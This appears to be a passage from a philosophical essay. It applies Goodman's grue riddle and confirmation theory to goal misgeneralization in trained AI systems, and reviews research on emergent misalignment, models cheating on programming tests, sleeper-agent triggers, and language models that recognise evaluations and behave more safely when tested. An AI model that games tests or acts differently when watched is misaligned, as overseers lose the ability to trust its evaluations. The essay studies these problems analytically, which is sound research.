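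Li and colleagues think the misbehaviour spreads unevenly. They tested 12 combinations of a model and a harmful dataset. Before the harmful training, they measured how far each of 822 prompts lay from the centre of the training data in the model's internal representations. Afterwards, another language model scored the answers for evil on a scale from 0 to 100. Answers to prompts closer to the training data tended to score higher, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and score. For the models without the harmful training, the correlation was only −0.07.

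The form of the examples mattered as well as their content. When Li and colleagues changed the format of a dataset, for instance by rewriting bad medical advice as computer code, the rate of misaligned answers fell by an average of 52.5%.

They also argue that the models had not acquired a general evil persona. Models merely told to be evil scored higher on average, at 50 compared with 28 for models trained on insecure code, but their scores had no consistent relationship with distance. The correlation ranged from −0.66 in one of these instructed models to +0.69 in another. The trained models' scores also depended on how a question ended, which would not normally be true of a settled malicious aim. Adding a few random fragments of text to the end of a question could change the score greatly, with an average spread of between 51 and 74 points depending on the model.

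The correlation of −0.73 probably overstates how predictable a single answer is. It is based on averages over groups of up to 20 prompts and on the network layer that gave the best result for each model, although many other layers showed the same pattern. The scores agreed only moderately with human scores (a correlation of 0.60). The evidence is also consistent with a weaker persona account, in which training strengthens a malicious character most in situations like those the training covered.

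In effect, these models projected "harmful in situations like these", and what the network treated as similar determined which situations counted. Quine gave similarity the same role in human induction, but in a network, researchers can measure similarity before training.

### Habits that stay with a prompt

*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that comes closer to Goodman's riddle. Developers often place fixed instructions, called a *system prompt*, before the user's message. The team trained a separate model for each of the 120 combinations of two small language models, four behaviours and 15 system prompts. Each model's training examples showed the behaviour under only one prompt, so they fitted both "do this" and a grue-like goal, "do this under this prompt, and otherwise carry on as before".

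The four behaviours were mentioning goblins, reasoning briefly, praising the user's solution to a problem, and cheating on programming tests. The first was based on a real case in which OpenAI had rewarded a chatbot for metaphors about creatures while it played a nerdy character, and the chatbot began to mention goblins in other conversations.

Models that learned to mention goblins under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant" also did so under many other prompts, but with some training prompts the habit stayed confined to the training prompt. To measure how confined a behaviour was, the team subtracted its average rate under the other prompts from its rate under the training prompt. In one comparison, which used a playful character, the difference was 61.9 percentage points for goblins.

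Zhao and colleagues hypothesize that a model has a default character that influences all its others. On this account, a habit spreads when the training prompt leaves the default character largely in place, because training then changes that character, but a prompt that produces a very different character limits the change to that one. Before training, they measured how far each prompt moved a model's internal state from its default. The further the prompt moved it, the more narrowly the trained behaviour generalized, with correlations of 0.72 in one model and 0.59 in the other. Distance would then account for about half of the variation in the first model and a third in the second.

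They also tested the explanation by intervening. They first trained a model to answer under the playful prompt as it would without any prompt, then taught it the new behaviours. The difference fell from 61.9 to 51.3 points for goblins, from 26.0 to 5.6 for praise and from 18.5 to about zero for cheating. This is better evidence than the correlations, though it leaves most of the goblin result unexplained.

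The examples of praise were ambiguous in a second way. The user's solution was always correct in training, so the examples fitted "praise correct solutions" and "praise whatever the user proposes" equally well. The team tested the models on wrong solutions. Without the intervention, the playful model confirmed wrong solutions 26 percentage points more often under its training prompt than under others. It had at least partly learned to praise whatever the user proposes, and had partly tied that behavior to the prompt.

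### Passing the tests instead of doing the task

Designers have to turn what they want into a score, so "score well" is a natural proxy in almost any training. They can move a coin away from a wall, but they can't so easily separate doing a task well from scoring well on it. If the score is accurate, a system with either goal behaves the same way.

When Zhao and colleagues trained models by reinforcement learning on tasks where cheating was possible, the models cheated 42% to 55% of the time, depending on the prompt. In the programming tasks, cheating meant passing the tests the model could see while failing hidden ones. Citing MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), they add that cheating learned under one prompt can persist even under prompts that forbid it. The team also tried a penalty that kept a model's answers under a reference prompt close to what they had been before. With this penalty,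 the models cheated at most 0.2% of the time under every prompt tested, and they still became more accurate.

These results suggest that systems readily learn the proxy "score well", but the test was less clean than the coin experiment's test of "move right". In CoinRun, an agent earned the same reward whether it was after the coin or the wall. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, cheating could earn reward that honest work did not, so the training favored the proxy over the intended goal. A model that cheats also may not be pursuing the score, because it may have learned only a few tricks that work on certain kinds of tests. A cleaner experiment would train a system with a score it cannot cheat, open a loophole afterwards, and see whether the system looks for it.

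### Natural proxies, grue-like goals and the choice of cases

| System | What training held fixed | Behaviour after the change | What carried over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin agent | The coin was at the right-hand end | Ran past the coin and through the wall | A natural proxy |
| Coin agent with some variety | The coin was in the last fifth of the level | Went for coins anywhere | The intended goal |
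| Gem agent | The gem was yellow | Chose a yellow star over a red gem | A natural proxy |
| Sphere agent | The partner knew the order | Followed a partner that was always wrong | A natural proxy |
| Shield agent | Monsters were nearly always present | Collected some useless shields | Something between the intended goal and a proxy |
| Insecure-code models | The subject was programming | Gave harmful answers elsewhere, especially to prompts like the training data | A broad tendency that faded with distance |
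| Goblin models | One system prompt | Mentioned goblins everywhere or mainly under that prompt | Either a general habit or a grue-like one |

In the clear failures in games, agents pursued natural proxies for the intended goal, and none did anything as contrived as running back to the start when the coin had moved. This supports the view that training favours simple goals, but the researchers' method made grue-like goals hard to find. Shah and colleagues counted a case as an example only if the system was visibly competent in the new situation and they could name a task that it did almost perfectly there. A system that behaved well in training and arbitrarily elsewhere would not have qualified. The tests also covered only the changes that researchers thought to make.

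Some results fit neither category. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues moved the cheese around a single maze, some of their agents reached it in certain positions but not others, and better training increased the number of positions in which they succeeded. This is closer to the patchwork of habits that reductionists expect than to a single wrong goal.

Training can evidently produce conditional rules in language models, even though such rules may seem contrived. Zhao and colleagues' models often showed a habit only under one prompt, although the examples contained no instruction to do so. The condition was easy to learn because the prompt was always visible and described a recognizable character. Anthropic's sleeper agents also followed a rule with a visible trigger, but the researchers had trained them to do so deliberately. Developers might also create such rules while trying to remove bad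 behaviour. Li and colleagues cite a 2026 paper in which Dubiński and colleagues argue that common interventions can hide emergent misalignment behind triggers in the context.

None of these experiments measures how often trained systems acquire wrong goals. In the coin game, researchers chose a feature they expected to mislead the agent, held it fixed throughout training, and then changed it. The agent's failure shows that a system can acquire a wrong goal, but the game had many other fixed features that might have changed without harm. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to fail, and that these provide little evidence of how likely failure is in practice. They also had to adjust some of the games before a clear failure appeared, and they dropped other ideas. In one of those, a language model sometimes made up facts when it summarized essays, but not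 in a way that suggested any particular goal.

Natural proxies also turn up when nobody is looking for them, as the sphere agent shows. Shah and colleagues mention a system for diagnosing skin cancer that was more likely to classify a growth as malignant if the photograph included a ruler. Another system, for detecting pneumonia in X-rays, was more likely to find it in images from hospitals with sicker patients.

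It can be hard to decide whether a system has carried a wrong goal into a new situation. InstructGPT, an early assistant from OpenAI, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store, although its developers wanted it to be harmless. It seems to have learned the goal "give informative answers", which matched the intended goal as long as the questions were innocent. But OpenAI had told the people who rated answers during training to put helpfulness first. If they would have preferred the advice to a refusal, the model had learned what they rewarded.

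The language models in these experiments may also be unrealistic stand-ins for models that undergo broader training, such as the training that produces a chatbot. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) raises this concern about models trained on a narrow subject. It reports that such training shifts a model's internal activity so strongly that researchers can recognize the subject from how the model processes the first few words of unrelated text. A habit might spread further, or less far, when a model learns it among thousands of others.

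Shah and colleagues propose estimating how often systems learn a wrong goal by varying the fixed features of a training set one by one and counting how many of the changes bring out such a goal. Zhao and colleagues came closer to this by training and testing every combination in a grid of behaviours and prompts, instead of picking out the ones that failed. But any average taken from the grid would depend on which 15 prompts they chose. More prompts like "You are a helpful assistant" would have made the habits look general, and more prompts describing unusual characters would have made them look grue-like.

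## Whether a preference built into training counts as evidence

A failure rate describes what a training method tends to produce, even if the rate depends on the choice of prompts. A developer may want to cite such a rate as a reason to trust a newly trained system. The system's good behaviour is not evidence for the intended goal over its proxies, because they all make that behaviour equally likely. The developer would therefore be relying on a preference built into the training, and people disagree about whether such a preference is evidence.

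### Two senses of "confirmed"

Part of the disagreement is about words. Carnap noticed that people use "confirmed" in two ways. They may mean that some evidence made a hypothesis more probable than it was before, or that the hypothesis is highly probable given everything known. He called the latter *firmness* and the former an *increase in firmness*. For a hypothesis *h*, evidence *e* and background knowledge *k*:

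- **Increase in firmness:** P(*h* | *e*, *k*) > P(*h* | *k*)
- **Firmness:** P(*h* | *e*, *k*) > 1/2, or some higher threshold

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confirmation* (2013) illustrates the difference with a rare disease. Suppose that one person in 1,000 has the disease, and a test detects 99% of cases but also gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. A positive result confirms the disease in the sense that it raises its probability, from 0.1% to about 2%, but the patient is almost certainly healthy. Similarly, The Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2005) points out that a single instance may make a generalization more probable but cannot, in general, make it probable.

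In the coin game, suppose an observer knows a good deal about how such agents turn out and starts with a probability of 0.90 for "get the coin", 0.08 for "reach the right-hand end" and 0.02 for the grue-like goal. Perfect training episodes leave these probabilities unchanged, so they do not confirm the intended goal over its proxies in the sense of raising its probability. The goal is still well supported in the sense of firmness, because its probability is high, but all of that support comes from what the observer knew beforehand.

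The same evidence can make each of several incompatible hypotheses more probable. If antibiotics fail to cure an infection, for example, several viral diagnoses become more probable. In the longer list of goals considered earlier, one perfect episode eliminated goals such as "stay near the start" and doubled the probabilities of the rest. Philosophers have proposed several ways to measure such a gain, and these give different results for which goal gained more.

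| Measure of the gain | "Get the coin" (0.15 to 0.30) | "Reach the right-hand end" (0.30 to 0.60) |
|---|---|---|
| New probability divided by old | 2 | 2 |
| New probability minus old | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Probability of the episode if the agent has the goal, divided by its probability if not | 2.4 | 3.5 |

By the last two measures, the episode supports the proxy more than the intended goal, but only because the proxy started ahead. The odds between them are 1:2 both before and after the episode. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports some consensus that the measure in the top row faces compelling objections, so inferring "equally confirmed" from "equally likely under both goals" requires care, and the odds are a safer guide.

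The same episode lowers the total probability of a wrong goal from 0.85 to 0.70, so good behaviour in training is some evidence against a wrong goal. If bad behaviour would make a wrong goal more probable, good behaviour must make one less probable. They cannot both be evidence of a wrong goal in general, although good behaviour can raise the probability of a particular wrong goal, such as one that leads the system to pretend.

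Carnap hoped that logic alone could fix the starting probabilities, but many philosophers now think the difficulties are insurmountable. *Logical Foundations of Evidential Support* (2022) proposes giving up his attempt to connect confirmation with how strongly people should believe something, and studying evidential support through the increase in probability instead. That makes sense for finding out what an experiment contributed. But a developer deciding whether to release a system needs to know how probable it is that the system is safe, so it matters where the observer's 0.90 came from.

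### Opinion, cause and background facts

A sceptic can say that a prior is just what somebody believed before seeing the evidence, and that training the system for longer cannot turn that belief into a finding. Evan Hubinger drew a practical conclusion from this in a remark that Astral Codex Ten quotes. He argued that if developers cannot remove a deceptive rule once a system has it, arguments about inductive bias are the only reason to expect safety. He wrote that "you don't end up with much of a defense" if those arguments are uncertain.

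How weak the defence is depends on the probabilities involved. Suppose a developer is 80% sure that inductive bias rules out deception, and puts the probability of deception at 30% if it does not. The overall probability of deception is then 0.2 × 0.3, or 6%. The argument has removed four fifths of the risk, so it is a real reason to worry less. But a 6% chance of crashing would be unacceptable in an aircraft, and Hubinger's remark is right about what a developer needs before relying on a powerful system. It does not follow that an uncertain argument is worthless.

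The sceptic's premise is also doubtful, because a prior need not be an opinion. In the medical example, the figure of one in 1,000 was a prior relative to the test, but somebody got it by counting patients. An inductive bias can also be found by observation, because it is a causal fact about how a training method turns data into networks, much as a machine's precision is a fact about how it cuts screws. If 99% of the screws from a machine have fitted, a buyer has evidence about the next one before trying it. Mingard and colleagues measured a bias in this sense when they sampled random networks to see which functions came up most often. Zhao and colleagues did so too when they found that the distance between prompts partly predicted how far a habit would spread. On this view, the uncertainty in Hubinger's arguments is a reason to measure more.

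Sterkenburg (2023), in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, connects this attitude with a tradition that includes the philosophers Charles Peirce, Isaac Levi and Bas van Fraassen. They rejected the demand that people trace every belief back to an ultimate justification. In their view, an inquirer always starts with some beliefs that nobody seriously doubts, and the useful question is how to improve them. A learning method fits this picture because it needs a small amount of prior knowledge, which it turns into a larger amount of new knowledge.

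Elliott Sober, a philosopher of science, takes the more restrictive position that simplicity is a reason to believe something only where background facts make it one. A case from *Methodological Blind Spots in Machine Learning Fairness* shows why one might agree. A company discriminates against women for twenty years, then trains a system on its old applications. The simplest pattern in the records is that women perform worse. Anyone who knows the company's history has reason to distrust that pattern, however simple it is. The paper also objects that learning theory treats the simplest hypothesis as the one most likely to lead to the truth.

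On Sober's view, "get the coin" is a better hypothesis in the coin game than the grue-like goal if networks of this sort, trained in this way, tend to learn the shorter rule. Being shorter is not enough by itself. Someone who regards bias as a causal fact can accept this, since the measurements are supposed to establish that tendency. The two positions differ mainly on how widely the measurements generalize. A study of one kind of network supports predictions about another kind only if further facts connect the two.

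### A record of twenty systems

An invented example shows how much such measurements could establish. Suppose researchers trained 20 comparable systems, tested each in situations where the intended goal and its proxies call for different behaviour, and found that 14 had adopted the intended goal. A developer now trains another system of the same kind and has seen only its behaviour in training.

Let the unknown share of such systems that adopt the intended goal be equally likely, beforehand, to have any value from 0 to 1. The probability that the next system adopts it is then

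(14 + 1) / (20 + 2) = 15/22 ≈ 0.68

Without the record, the probability that the new system has the intended goal would have been 0.5. The record raises that probability and leaves it above one half, so it confirms the hypothesis in both of Carnap's senses. The system's own training behaviour could do neither when the rival hypothesis is a proxy goal. A preference built into training counts as evidence here, although the evidence consists of other systems' behaviour in revealing tests.

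The developer may also doubt that the new system is of the same kind. It may be larger, or have learned from different data. Suppose there is a 0.2 chance that it is of a different kind, about which the developer knows nothing and gives a probability of 0.5. The figure becomes

0.8 × 0.68 + 0.2 × 0.5 ≈ 0.65

This change is small only because the record was already mixed, and the same doubt matters much more when the record is good.

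| Systems with the intended goal | Next system, if of the same kind | Next system, with a 0.2 chance that it is of a different kind |
|---|---|---|
| 14 of 20 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| 140 of 200 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| 20 of 20 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| 2,000 of 2,000 | 0.9995 | 0.90 |

A hundred times as many perfect results raise the last figure only from 0.86 to 0.90, and more results from old systems cannot push it past that. To get a higher figure, the developer needs a reason to think that the new system resembles the old ones.

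The value of 0.5 for an unfamiliar kind of system is also questionable, because the principle of indifference gives a lower number if one lists more wrong goals. In the original example, changing this value would move the figure of 0.65 by at most 0.1. The figure would be 0.55 if every system of the unfamiliar kind had the wrong goal, and 0.75 if every one had the right goal.

Deciding which test results to count also takes judgment. If the developer decides that two of the six failures were due to a faulty test and leaves them out, the record becomes 14 of 18, and the probability for a system of the same kind rises from 0.68 to 0.75. Scorzato mentions questions like "was the device malfunctioning that day?" as a common way to make almost any theory fit the data. Scientists face such questions all the time and can test only a few of the possible answers. A developer who wants to release a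 system has a motive to find faults in the tests it failed.

### A preference that may have a limit

Suppose all 20 systems were below a certain level of capability. The researchers might sum up their record as "the bias favours intended goals", but it fits equally well with "the bias favours intended goals below that level and other goals above it". Both hypotheses give 14 successes in 20 the same probability, so the record cannot change the odds between them. This is Goodman's riddle with capability in place of the time *t* and training methods in place of emeralds.

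The riddle also explains why the developer could not have got the figure of 0.2 from the record. The figure expresses how seriously the developer takes hypotheses of the second sort, and observing old systems could not raise or lower it. Many ordinary things have limits, which counts against the objection that a bias with a built-in limit is as contrived as "grue". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the philosopher Colin Howson's example of water, which is liquid above 0 degrees Celsius and solid below. A person who had only handled water between 10 and 90 degrees would always have found it liquid. Water at 1 degree still pours much like water at 20, so even careful measurements close to the limit would give little warning.

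The hypothesis that the bias holds only up to some level of capability is also much more credible than one on which it reverses on an arbitrary date. A system can behave well as a pretence only if it understands that people are training it, and weaker systems may not understand this. A record of such systems would contain no cases of pretence, whatever the training method does to stronger ones. But greater capability could also help, because a stronger system may have a better concept of what its users want, which would make the intended goal easier for training to find.

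The person who knows only warm water could learn something from other liquids. If oil and wax harden when they cool, the person could reasonably suspect that water does too. An overhypothesis of this sort, about how training methods behave as systems become more capable, would help the developer most. Researchers could gather evidence for one by comparing several methods over a wide range of capability. If the share of intended goals stayed level throughout, the results would rule out limits within that range but not above it.

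Moving up in small steps helps for the same reason, but less than it seems to. Suppose a limit is equally likely to lie in any of the next ten steps. The chance of crossing it at the first step is only 0.1, but a developer who takes all ten steps will certainly cross it.

Evidence about how methods change with capability also comes from existing systems, so any generalization from it could hold only up to the capabilities seen so far. No further layer of evidence will end this regress. Engineers face the same regress when they build a bridge, but they usually keep the load well within the tested range. AI developers intend to leave the tested range because they are trying to build more capable systems.

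### No free lunch

The *no-free-lunch theorems* rule out a mathematical proof that a preference for simplicity works everywhere. Such a proof would have made the record unnecessary. Suppose an agent will meet three new kinds of level and will either go for the coin or ignore it in each. There are eight possible outcomes, with 24 predictions to make in total. An observer who always predicts "it goes for the coin" gets 12 right, as does one who always predicts the opposite or follows any other fixed pattern. As Sterkenburg describes the general result, every learning method fails in some possible situations where another method would succeed.

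Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist, used these theorems against the claim that a simpler hypothesis is likely to make fewer errors on new cases. He argued that for every domain where the simpler hypothesis is more accurate, there is another where the more complex one is. Sterkenburg agrees, but thinks this leaves room for a justification that depends on assumptions about the problem. The theorems imply that no one can show by mathematics alone that some of the eight outcomes are more probable than others, though some may be. This fits Sober's view that a bias is only as good as its match with the facts.

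### What learning theory justifies

Sterkenburg's argument for simplicity concerns the class of rules a learner considers. The *VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension* of a class is the largest number of cases that its rules can label in every possible way. For example, the rules of the form "the agent goes for the coin if it is at least *x* steps from the start" have dimension 1. Any one position of the coin gets a yes from some of these rules and a no from others, but no rule gives yes for the nearer of two positions and no for the farther. The class of all possible rules has infinite dimension because it can label any number of cases in every way. A class's VC dimension can be very different from its number of parameters. The class of sine curves has one adjustable number but an infinite VC dimension, because curves that oscillate fast enough can label arbitrarily large sets of points in every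 way.

According to the central theorem, a learner can be sure of getting close to the best rule in a class from enough random examples if, and only if, the dimension is finite. The number of examples it needs is roughly proportional to

(*d* − ln δ) / ε²

where *d* is the dimension, ε is how much worse than the best rule the learner may do, and δ is the chance of failure it accepts. If δ is 0.01, raising *d* from 1 to 100 multiplies the number of examples by about 19. Sterkenburg concludes that people should express what they already believe about a problem in as simple a class as they honestly can, because this gives them a better guarantee.

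This is a good reason to limit the options, but it does not favour "green". The class containing only "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are blue" has a dimension of 1, and so does the class containing only "all emeralds are grue" and "all emeralds are bleen", so the same guarantee applies to both. Sterkenburg cites the computer scientist Judea Pearl's 1978 observation that any other set of hypotheses of the same size would have served as well as the simple ones. The guarantee also covers only new cases from the same distribution as the examples, so it no longer applies once somebody moves the coin.

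In a 2025 sequel with the same main title, Sterkenburg defends a method that compares several classes and accepts a slightly worse fit in return for a simpler class. For each class, the method allows for a possible gap between training errors and true errors. The gap is proportional to

√((*d* − ln *w* − ln δ) / *m*)

where *m* is the number of examples and *w* is a weight the learner gives the class in advance. Suppose that a class of dimension 1 lies inside a class of dimension 20, with equal weights of 0.5, 1,000 examples and a δ of 0.05. Leaving out the constant multiplier, which is the same in each case, a learner that ignores the smaller class has an allowance of 0.152. A learner that prefers the smaller class has an allowance of 0.068 if it finds its rule there, and 0.154 if it has to look outside.

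In this example, the preference improves the guarantee a great deal if a simple rule works and weakens it very little if none does. That is why Sterkenburg can recommend it without assuming that the truth is simple. However, the learner has to divide up the rules and assign the weights before seeing the data, and the theory doesn't determine how. Bargagli Stoffi and colleagues, whose work Sterkenburg discusses, compared this method with one that has no preference for simplicity. The preference gave a better guarantee when a simple rule had produced the data and a worse one when a complex rule had. These guarantees also concern the worst case, so they don't show which method would do better on a given problem.

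Another benefit, according to both of Sterkenburg's papers, is that the learner's training errors will probably show whether its class contains a good rule. This safeguard doesn't help the designers of the coin game, because the proxy makes no errors in training.

### Reaching the truth without a sign of it

The philosopher Kevin Kelly rejects arguments of this type. As Sterkenburg reports, Kelly thinks that Occam's razor should help people choose the true theory, while learning theory is about passive prediction. People act on their theories, and their actions can change the distribution the predictions were about. This objection applies to AI systems, since releasing a system puts it in situations that were not in its training.

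Kelly argues instead that preferring simple theories helps people reach the truth efficiently, even though simplicity doesn't indicate which theory is true. Suppose that either all emeralds are green, or all those examined from some unknown point onwards are blue. One investigator expects green until she sees a blue emerald, then expects blue from there on, so she changes her mind at most once. Another begins by predicting blue from the tenth emerald onwards. If he keeps finding green ones after that, he must eventually change his mind and accept that all emeralds are green, or he would never reach the truth if that theory were true. If emerald 500 is then blue, he has to change his mind again. Anyone who predicts a colour change before seeing one runs this risk, so the first investigator's policy requires the fewest changes of mind in the worst case, even if green emeralds are no more probable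 than blue ones.

The result still depends on which alternatives the investigators consider. A grue speaker would list "all emeralds are grue" and, for every possible point, "grue up to that point and bleen afterwards". This list includes "all emeralds are green", because green emeralds are grue before *t* and bleen after it. By the same reasoning, the efficient policy for this list is to start with "all emeralds are grue".

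Someone testing an AI system could follow Kelly's policy by assuming that the system departs from the intended goal only in the kinds of situation where it has already done so. The tester would change their mind once for each new exception, and no other policy could guarantee fewer changes. But the tester could not use the policy to estimate whether another exception is coming. An investigator who is wrong about emeralds can correct the theory after finding a blue stone, but the tester may discover an exception only when the system causes the harm that the tests were meant to prevent.

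## Whether tests and internal inspection can settle what training leaves open

A tester can look for an exception, for example by moving the coin, rather than wait for one to turn up in use.

### A level with the coin in the middle

The observer gave "get the coin" a probability of 0.30, "reach the right-hand end" 0.60 and a grue-like goal 0.10, and 10,000 perfect training episodes did not change these probabilities. The observer now runs the agent on a level with the coin in the middle, and the agent takes the coin.

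The grue-like goal in that example sent the agent back to the start whenever the coin had moved, so it would fail this test. But one can easily write down another that passes, such as "get the coin in any level that the developers run, and otherwise run back to the start". Suppose that this goal, instead of the first, has the probability of 0.10, that an agent seeking the coin reaches it 95% of the time, and that an agent heading for the right-hand end runs into it by accident 5% of the time.

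| Goal | Prior | Likelihood of taking the moved coin | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Get the coin | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.285 | 0.70 |
| Reach the right-hand end | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.030 | 0.07 |
| Get the coin in the developers' levels, otherwise run back | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.095 | 0.23 |

One test has nearly ruled out the natural proxy, which had been the most probable goal. But the odds are still 3 to 1 for the intended goal, "get the coin", over the grue-like goal, because the test did not meet the condition under which the grue-like goal switches. A second success would bring the probability of the natural proxy below 0.01 and that of the intended goal to about 0.75. Running more levels of the same kind can never raise the probability of the intended goal above 0.75.

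Varied tests can rule out more of the grue-like goals if those goals switch under different conditions. Suppose half of their total probability belongs to goals that switch in long levels or in levels with a blue background, and the observer tests the agent in both kinds of level. If the agent keeps taking the coin, the odds rise from 3:1 to about 6:1. But no test can rule out a goal that switches only in levels the developers did not run.

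### Whether the examined cases would have been the same

Every time someone opens a refrigerator, the light inside is on. Nobody concludes that the light is always on, because people know it would have been off if the door had stayed shut. In 1975, the philosopher Frank Jackson used this sort of knowledge to explain what is wrong with projecting "grue". On his account, examined cases don't support a claim about unexamined ones if we know the examined cases would have been different had nobody examined them.

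An emerald dug up before *t* would still have been green if it had stayed in the ground, so it would have been bleen, not grue. The gemologist may therefore project "green" but not "grue". Unlike Carnap's complaint about dates, this argument does not depend on which words one starts from. *Counterfactuals and Grue* points out that grue speakers who otherwise believed what we do would agree about what the emerald would have been like in the ground.

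A more stubborn grue speaker might deny it and claim that the emerald would have been blue. Adina Roskies objected in 2008 that any way of showing this speaker to be wrong begs the question. *Counterfactuals and Grue* replies that the speaker now disagrees with us about how the world works, as well as about words. We think a stone keeps its colour when nobody looks at it because of our whole theory of light and matter, which we did not build by projecting "green" over emeralds. This reply is good as long as such a theory exists, but nobody has a comparable theory of trained networks that would tell us what an assistant would have done if nobody had been testing it.

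Peter Godfrey-Smith gave a related diagnosis in *Goodman's Problem and Scientific Methodology* (2003), treating grue as a sampling problem. The green emeralds in the notebook are grue only because somebody examined them, so the sampling process produced the property the gemologist wants to project. Statisticians guard against the same mistake when they check that a survey hasn't influenced its own answers. Jackson's condition depends on what the investigator knows, but Godfrey-Smith is concerned with whether the sample actually depends on the examination. A tester who sincerely believes that a system cannot recognize tests may be reasoning well, but the results will still be misleading if it can.

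Godfrey-Smith's condition may be too strict. It rules out projecting a property from a sample if the sample has it because of some further factor that other cases lack. Crows are black because of a pigment that albino crows lack, so the condition would seem to forbid even inferring "all crows are black" from many black crows. Similarly, some feature of the test levels will nearly always help explain an agent's success, and some later level will lack it, so testers who applied the condition strictly could not conclude anything.

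Jackson's original condition also misses another fault in a sample. Goodman defined an "emerose" as an examined emerald or an unexamined rose. Every examined emerose is green and would have been green even if no one had examined it, but this is no reason to expect green roses. In 1980 Jackson and Robert Pargetter repaired the condition by also requiring that the examined things would still have belonged to the same kind if no one had examined them. "A request to this assistant" can be like "emerose" if researchers write the requests before release and the public writes them afterwards. Even if the assistant's answers don't depend on whether anyone is testing it, its test record may reveal little about how it will answer the public.

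### Systems that can notice the examination

Emeralds easily meet Jackson's condition because they can't react to being examined, but an AI system may not meet it if it can tell a test from ordinary use and behaves differently in each.

Schramm (2014), in *Evidence, Hypothesis, and Grue*, uses a condition almost identical to Jackson's, though he thinks Jackson applied it unsuccessfully. For Schramm, an observation is significant evidence only if the observer also accepts what it implies about the unexamined case. Someone who records an emerald as green must accept that it would have been green if unexamined, while someone who records it as grue must accept that it would then have been blue. Nobody can accept both, so the observations in the notebook confirm at most one of the two generalizations. Schramm allows that in some cases the grue-like generalization is correct. The refrigerator light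 seems to be such a case, since people rightly believe that it is on when the door is open and off otherwise, without ever having seen it off. Similarly, a developer who accepted that an assistant would have misbehaved outside the test should take a perfect test record as grounds for expecting misbehavior after release.

In one respect, a trained network is easier to test than a person who might be acting. It computes a fixed function of its input, so if it receives exactly the same input in a test and in use, it will respond in the same way, apart from any random choices among its outputs. A test can mislead in Jackson's way only if the system's input during the test differs somehow from its input in use. The agent in the coin game sees only the screen, so it cannot have the goal "get the coin in any level that the developers run" unless those levels look different from others.

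Developers can test a language model by replaying real requests, which give it no sign that the replay is a test. But they can replay only what has already happened, and the most worrying situations may not have happened yet. A system that acts over many steps is harder to test this way, because developers have to simulate the replies to its emails and the results of its commands, and any of these could reveal the test.

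### Whether language models recognize tests

Language models often recognize tests. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) cite the UK AI Security Institute's results for two Anthropic models, taken from Anthropic's February 2026 account of the newer one, Claude Opus 4.6. When the institute asked the models afterward whether an interaction had been an evaluation, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of evaluations and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. But unprompted mentions of being tested fell from 11.0% of interactions with Opus 4.5 to 2.3% with Opus 4.6.

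The answers to direct questions suggest that the newer model was better at recognizing tests but said so less often without being asked. A developer who had counted only the spontaneous remarks would have concluded that it was less aware of being tested. The answers don't prove that the model had recognized each test at the time, because the question itself may make a model suspicious.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of a leading model's alignment. The model had remarked so often on being evaluated that the evaluator considered the results unreliable.

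A model can recognize a test without behaving differently in it, and studies disagree about how much behaviour changes. Donnelly and colleagues report that Schoen and colleagues added or removed thoughts about being tested in a model's written reasoning, and that this changed how often the model took covert actions. Aranguri and Bloom found that models that mention a test often behave more safely in it. But Knecht and colleagues made similar changes to the reasoning of openly available models and found small effects at most.

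Where there is an effect, it often makes systems look safer than they are. A system could pick up this behaviour without having a hidden goal, because human text is full of people acting more carefully when watched, as drivers do with a police car behind them.

### Looking for the switch

A system can have a grue-like goal only if it has some mechanism that detects the condition for switching. Researchers can look for that mechanism inside the network, much as someone who doubts that a refrigerator light goes off when the door closes can press the switch in the door frame.

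Heidari and colleagues looked for an internal distinction between tests and ordinary use in six openly available language models. They used a *probe*, a simple formula that computes one quantity from a network's internal activity. They built it by averaging the difference in activity between the two sides of 16 pairs of prompts, such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". They then applied the probe to real conversations and to questions from a published honesty test. Given a random conversation and a random test question, the probe at the best layer of each model scored the test question as more test-like over 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

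At least 93.9% of each model's answers to the honesty test contained no sign that the model had recognized an evaluation. The probe's readings barely predicted which answers contained one, with a correlation that never exceeded 0.19.

Finding such a distinction does little to support the grue-like hypothesis, because a model with the intended goal would very probably contain it too. Two of the six models had published versions from before post-training, and those versions already contained the distinction. This is to be expected, since recognizing exam questions helps a network predict human text. If systems of both kinds nearly always contain a test detector, finding one leaves the odds at 3 to 1. Failing to find one would be informative, but that now seems very unlikely for language models.

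A better question is whether anything the system does depends on the detector. Researchers can investigate this by *steering*, which means adding a chosen pattern to a network's internal activity while it runs. In an experiment described by Donnelly and colleagues, Hua and colleagues trained a model to add certain annotations to the code it wrote during evaluations, but not in ordinary use. Steering the model towards "ordinary use" during an evaluation reduced the annotations.

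Steering can help distinguish the two goals, which further levels could not do. Suppose that steering would make an agent with the grue-like goal behave as it does outside tests 60% of the time. If the observer steers the agent and it still takes the coin, that result has a probability of 0.95 if the agent wants the coin, and 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.41 if it has the grue-like goal. The odds that it wants the coin therefore rise from 3 to 1 to about 7 to 1. Repeating the experiment may add little, because a steering pattern that fails to trigger this agent's change in behavior once will probably fail every time.

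Steering can fail. Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to print a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it treated a prompt as an evaluation. Steering the model towards ordinary use cut the rate of the sign from 14.8% to 0.9% in real conversations, but only from 99.7% to 90.6% on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Adding a sentence to the instructions saying that this was not an evaluation cut the rate on the same test to 0.1%. But this model, unlike a system that was pretending, had no motive to doubt the sentence.

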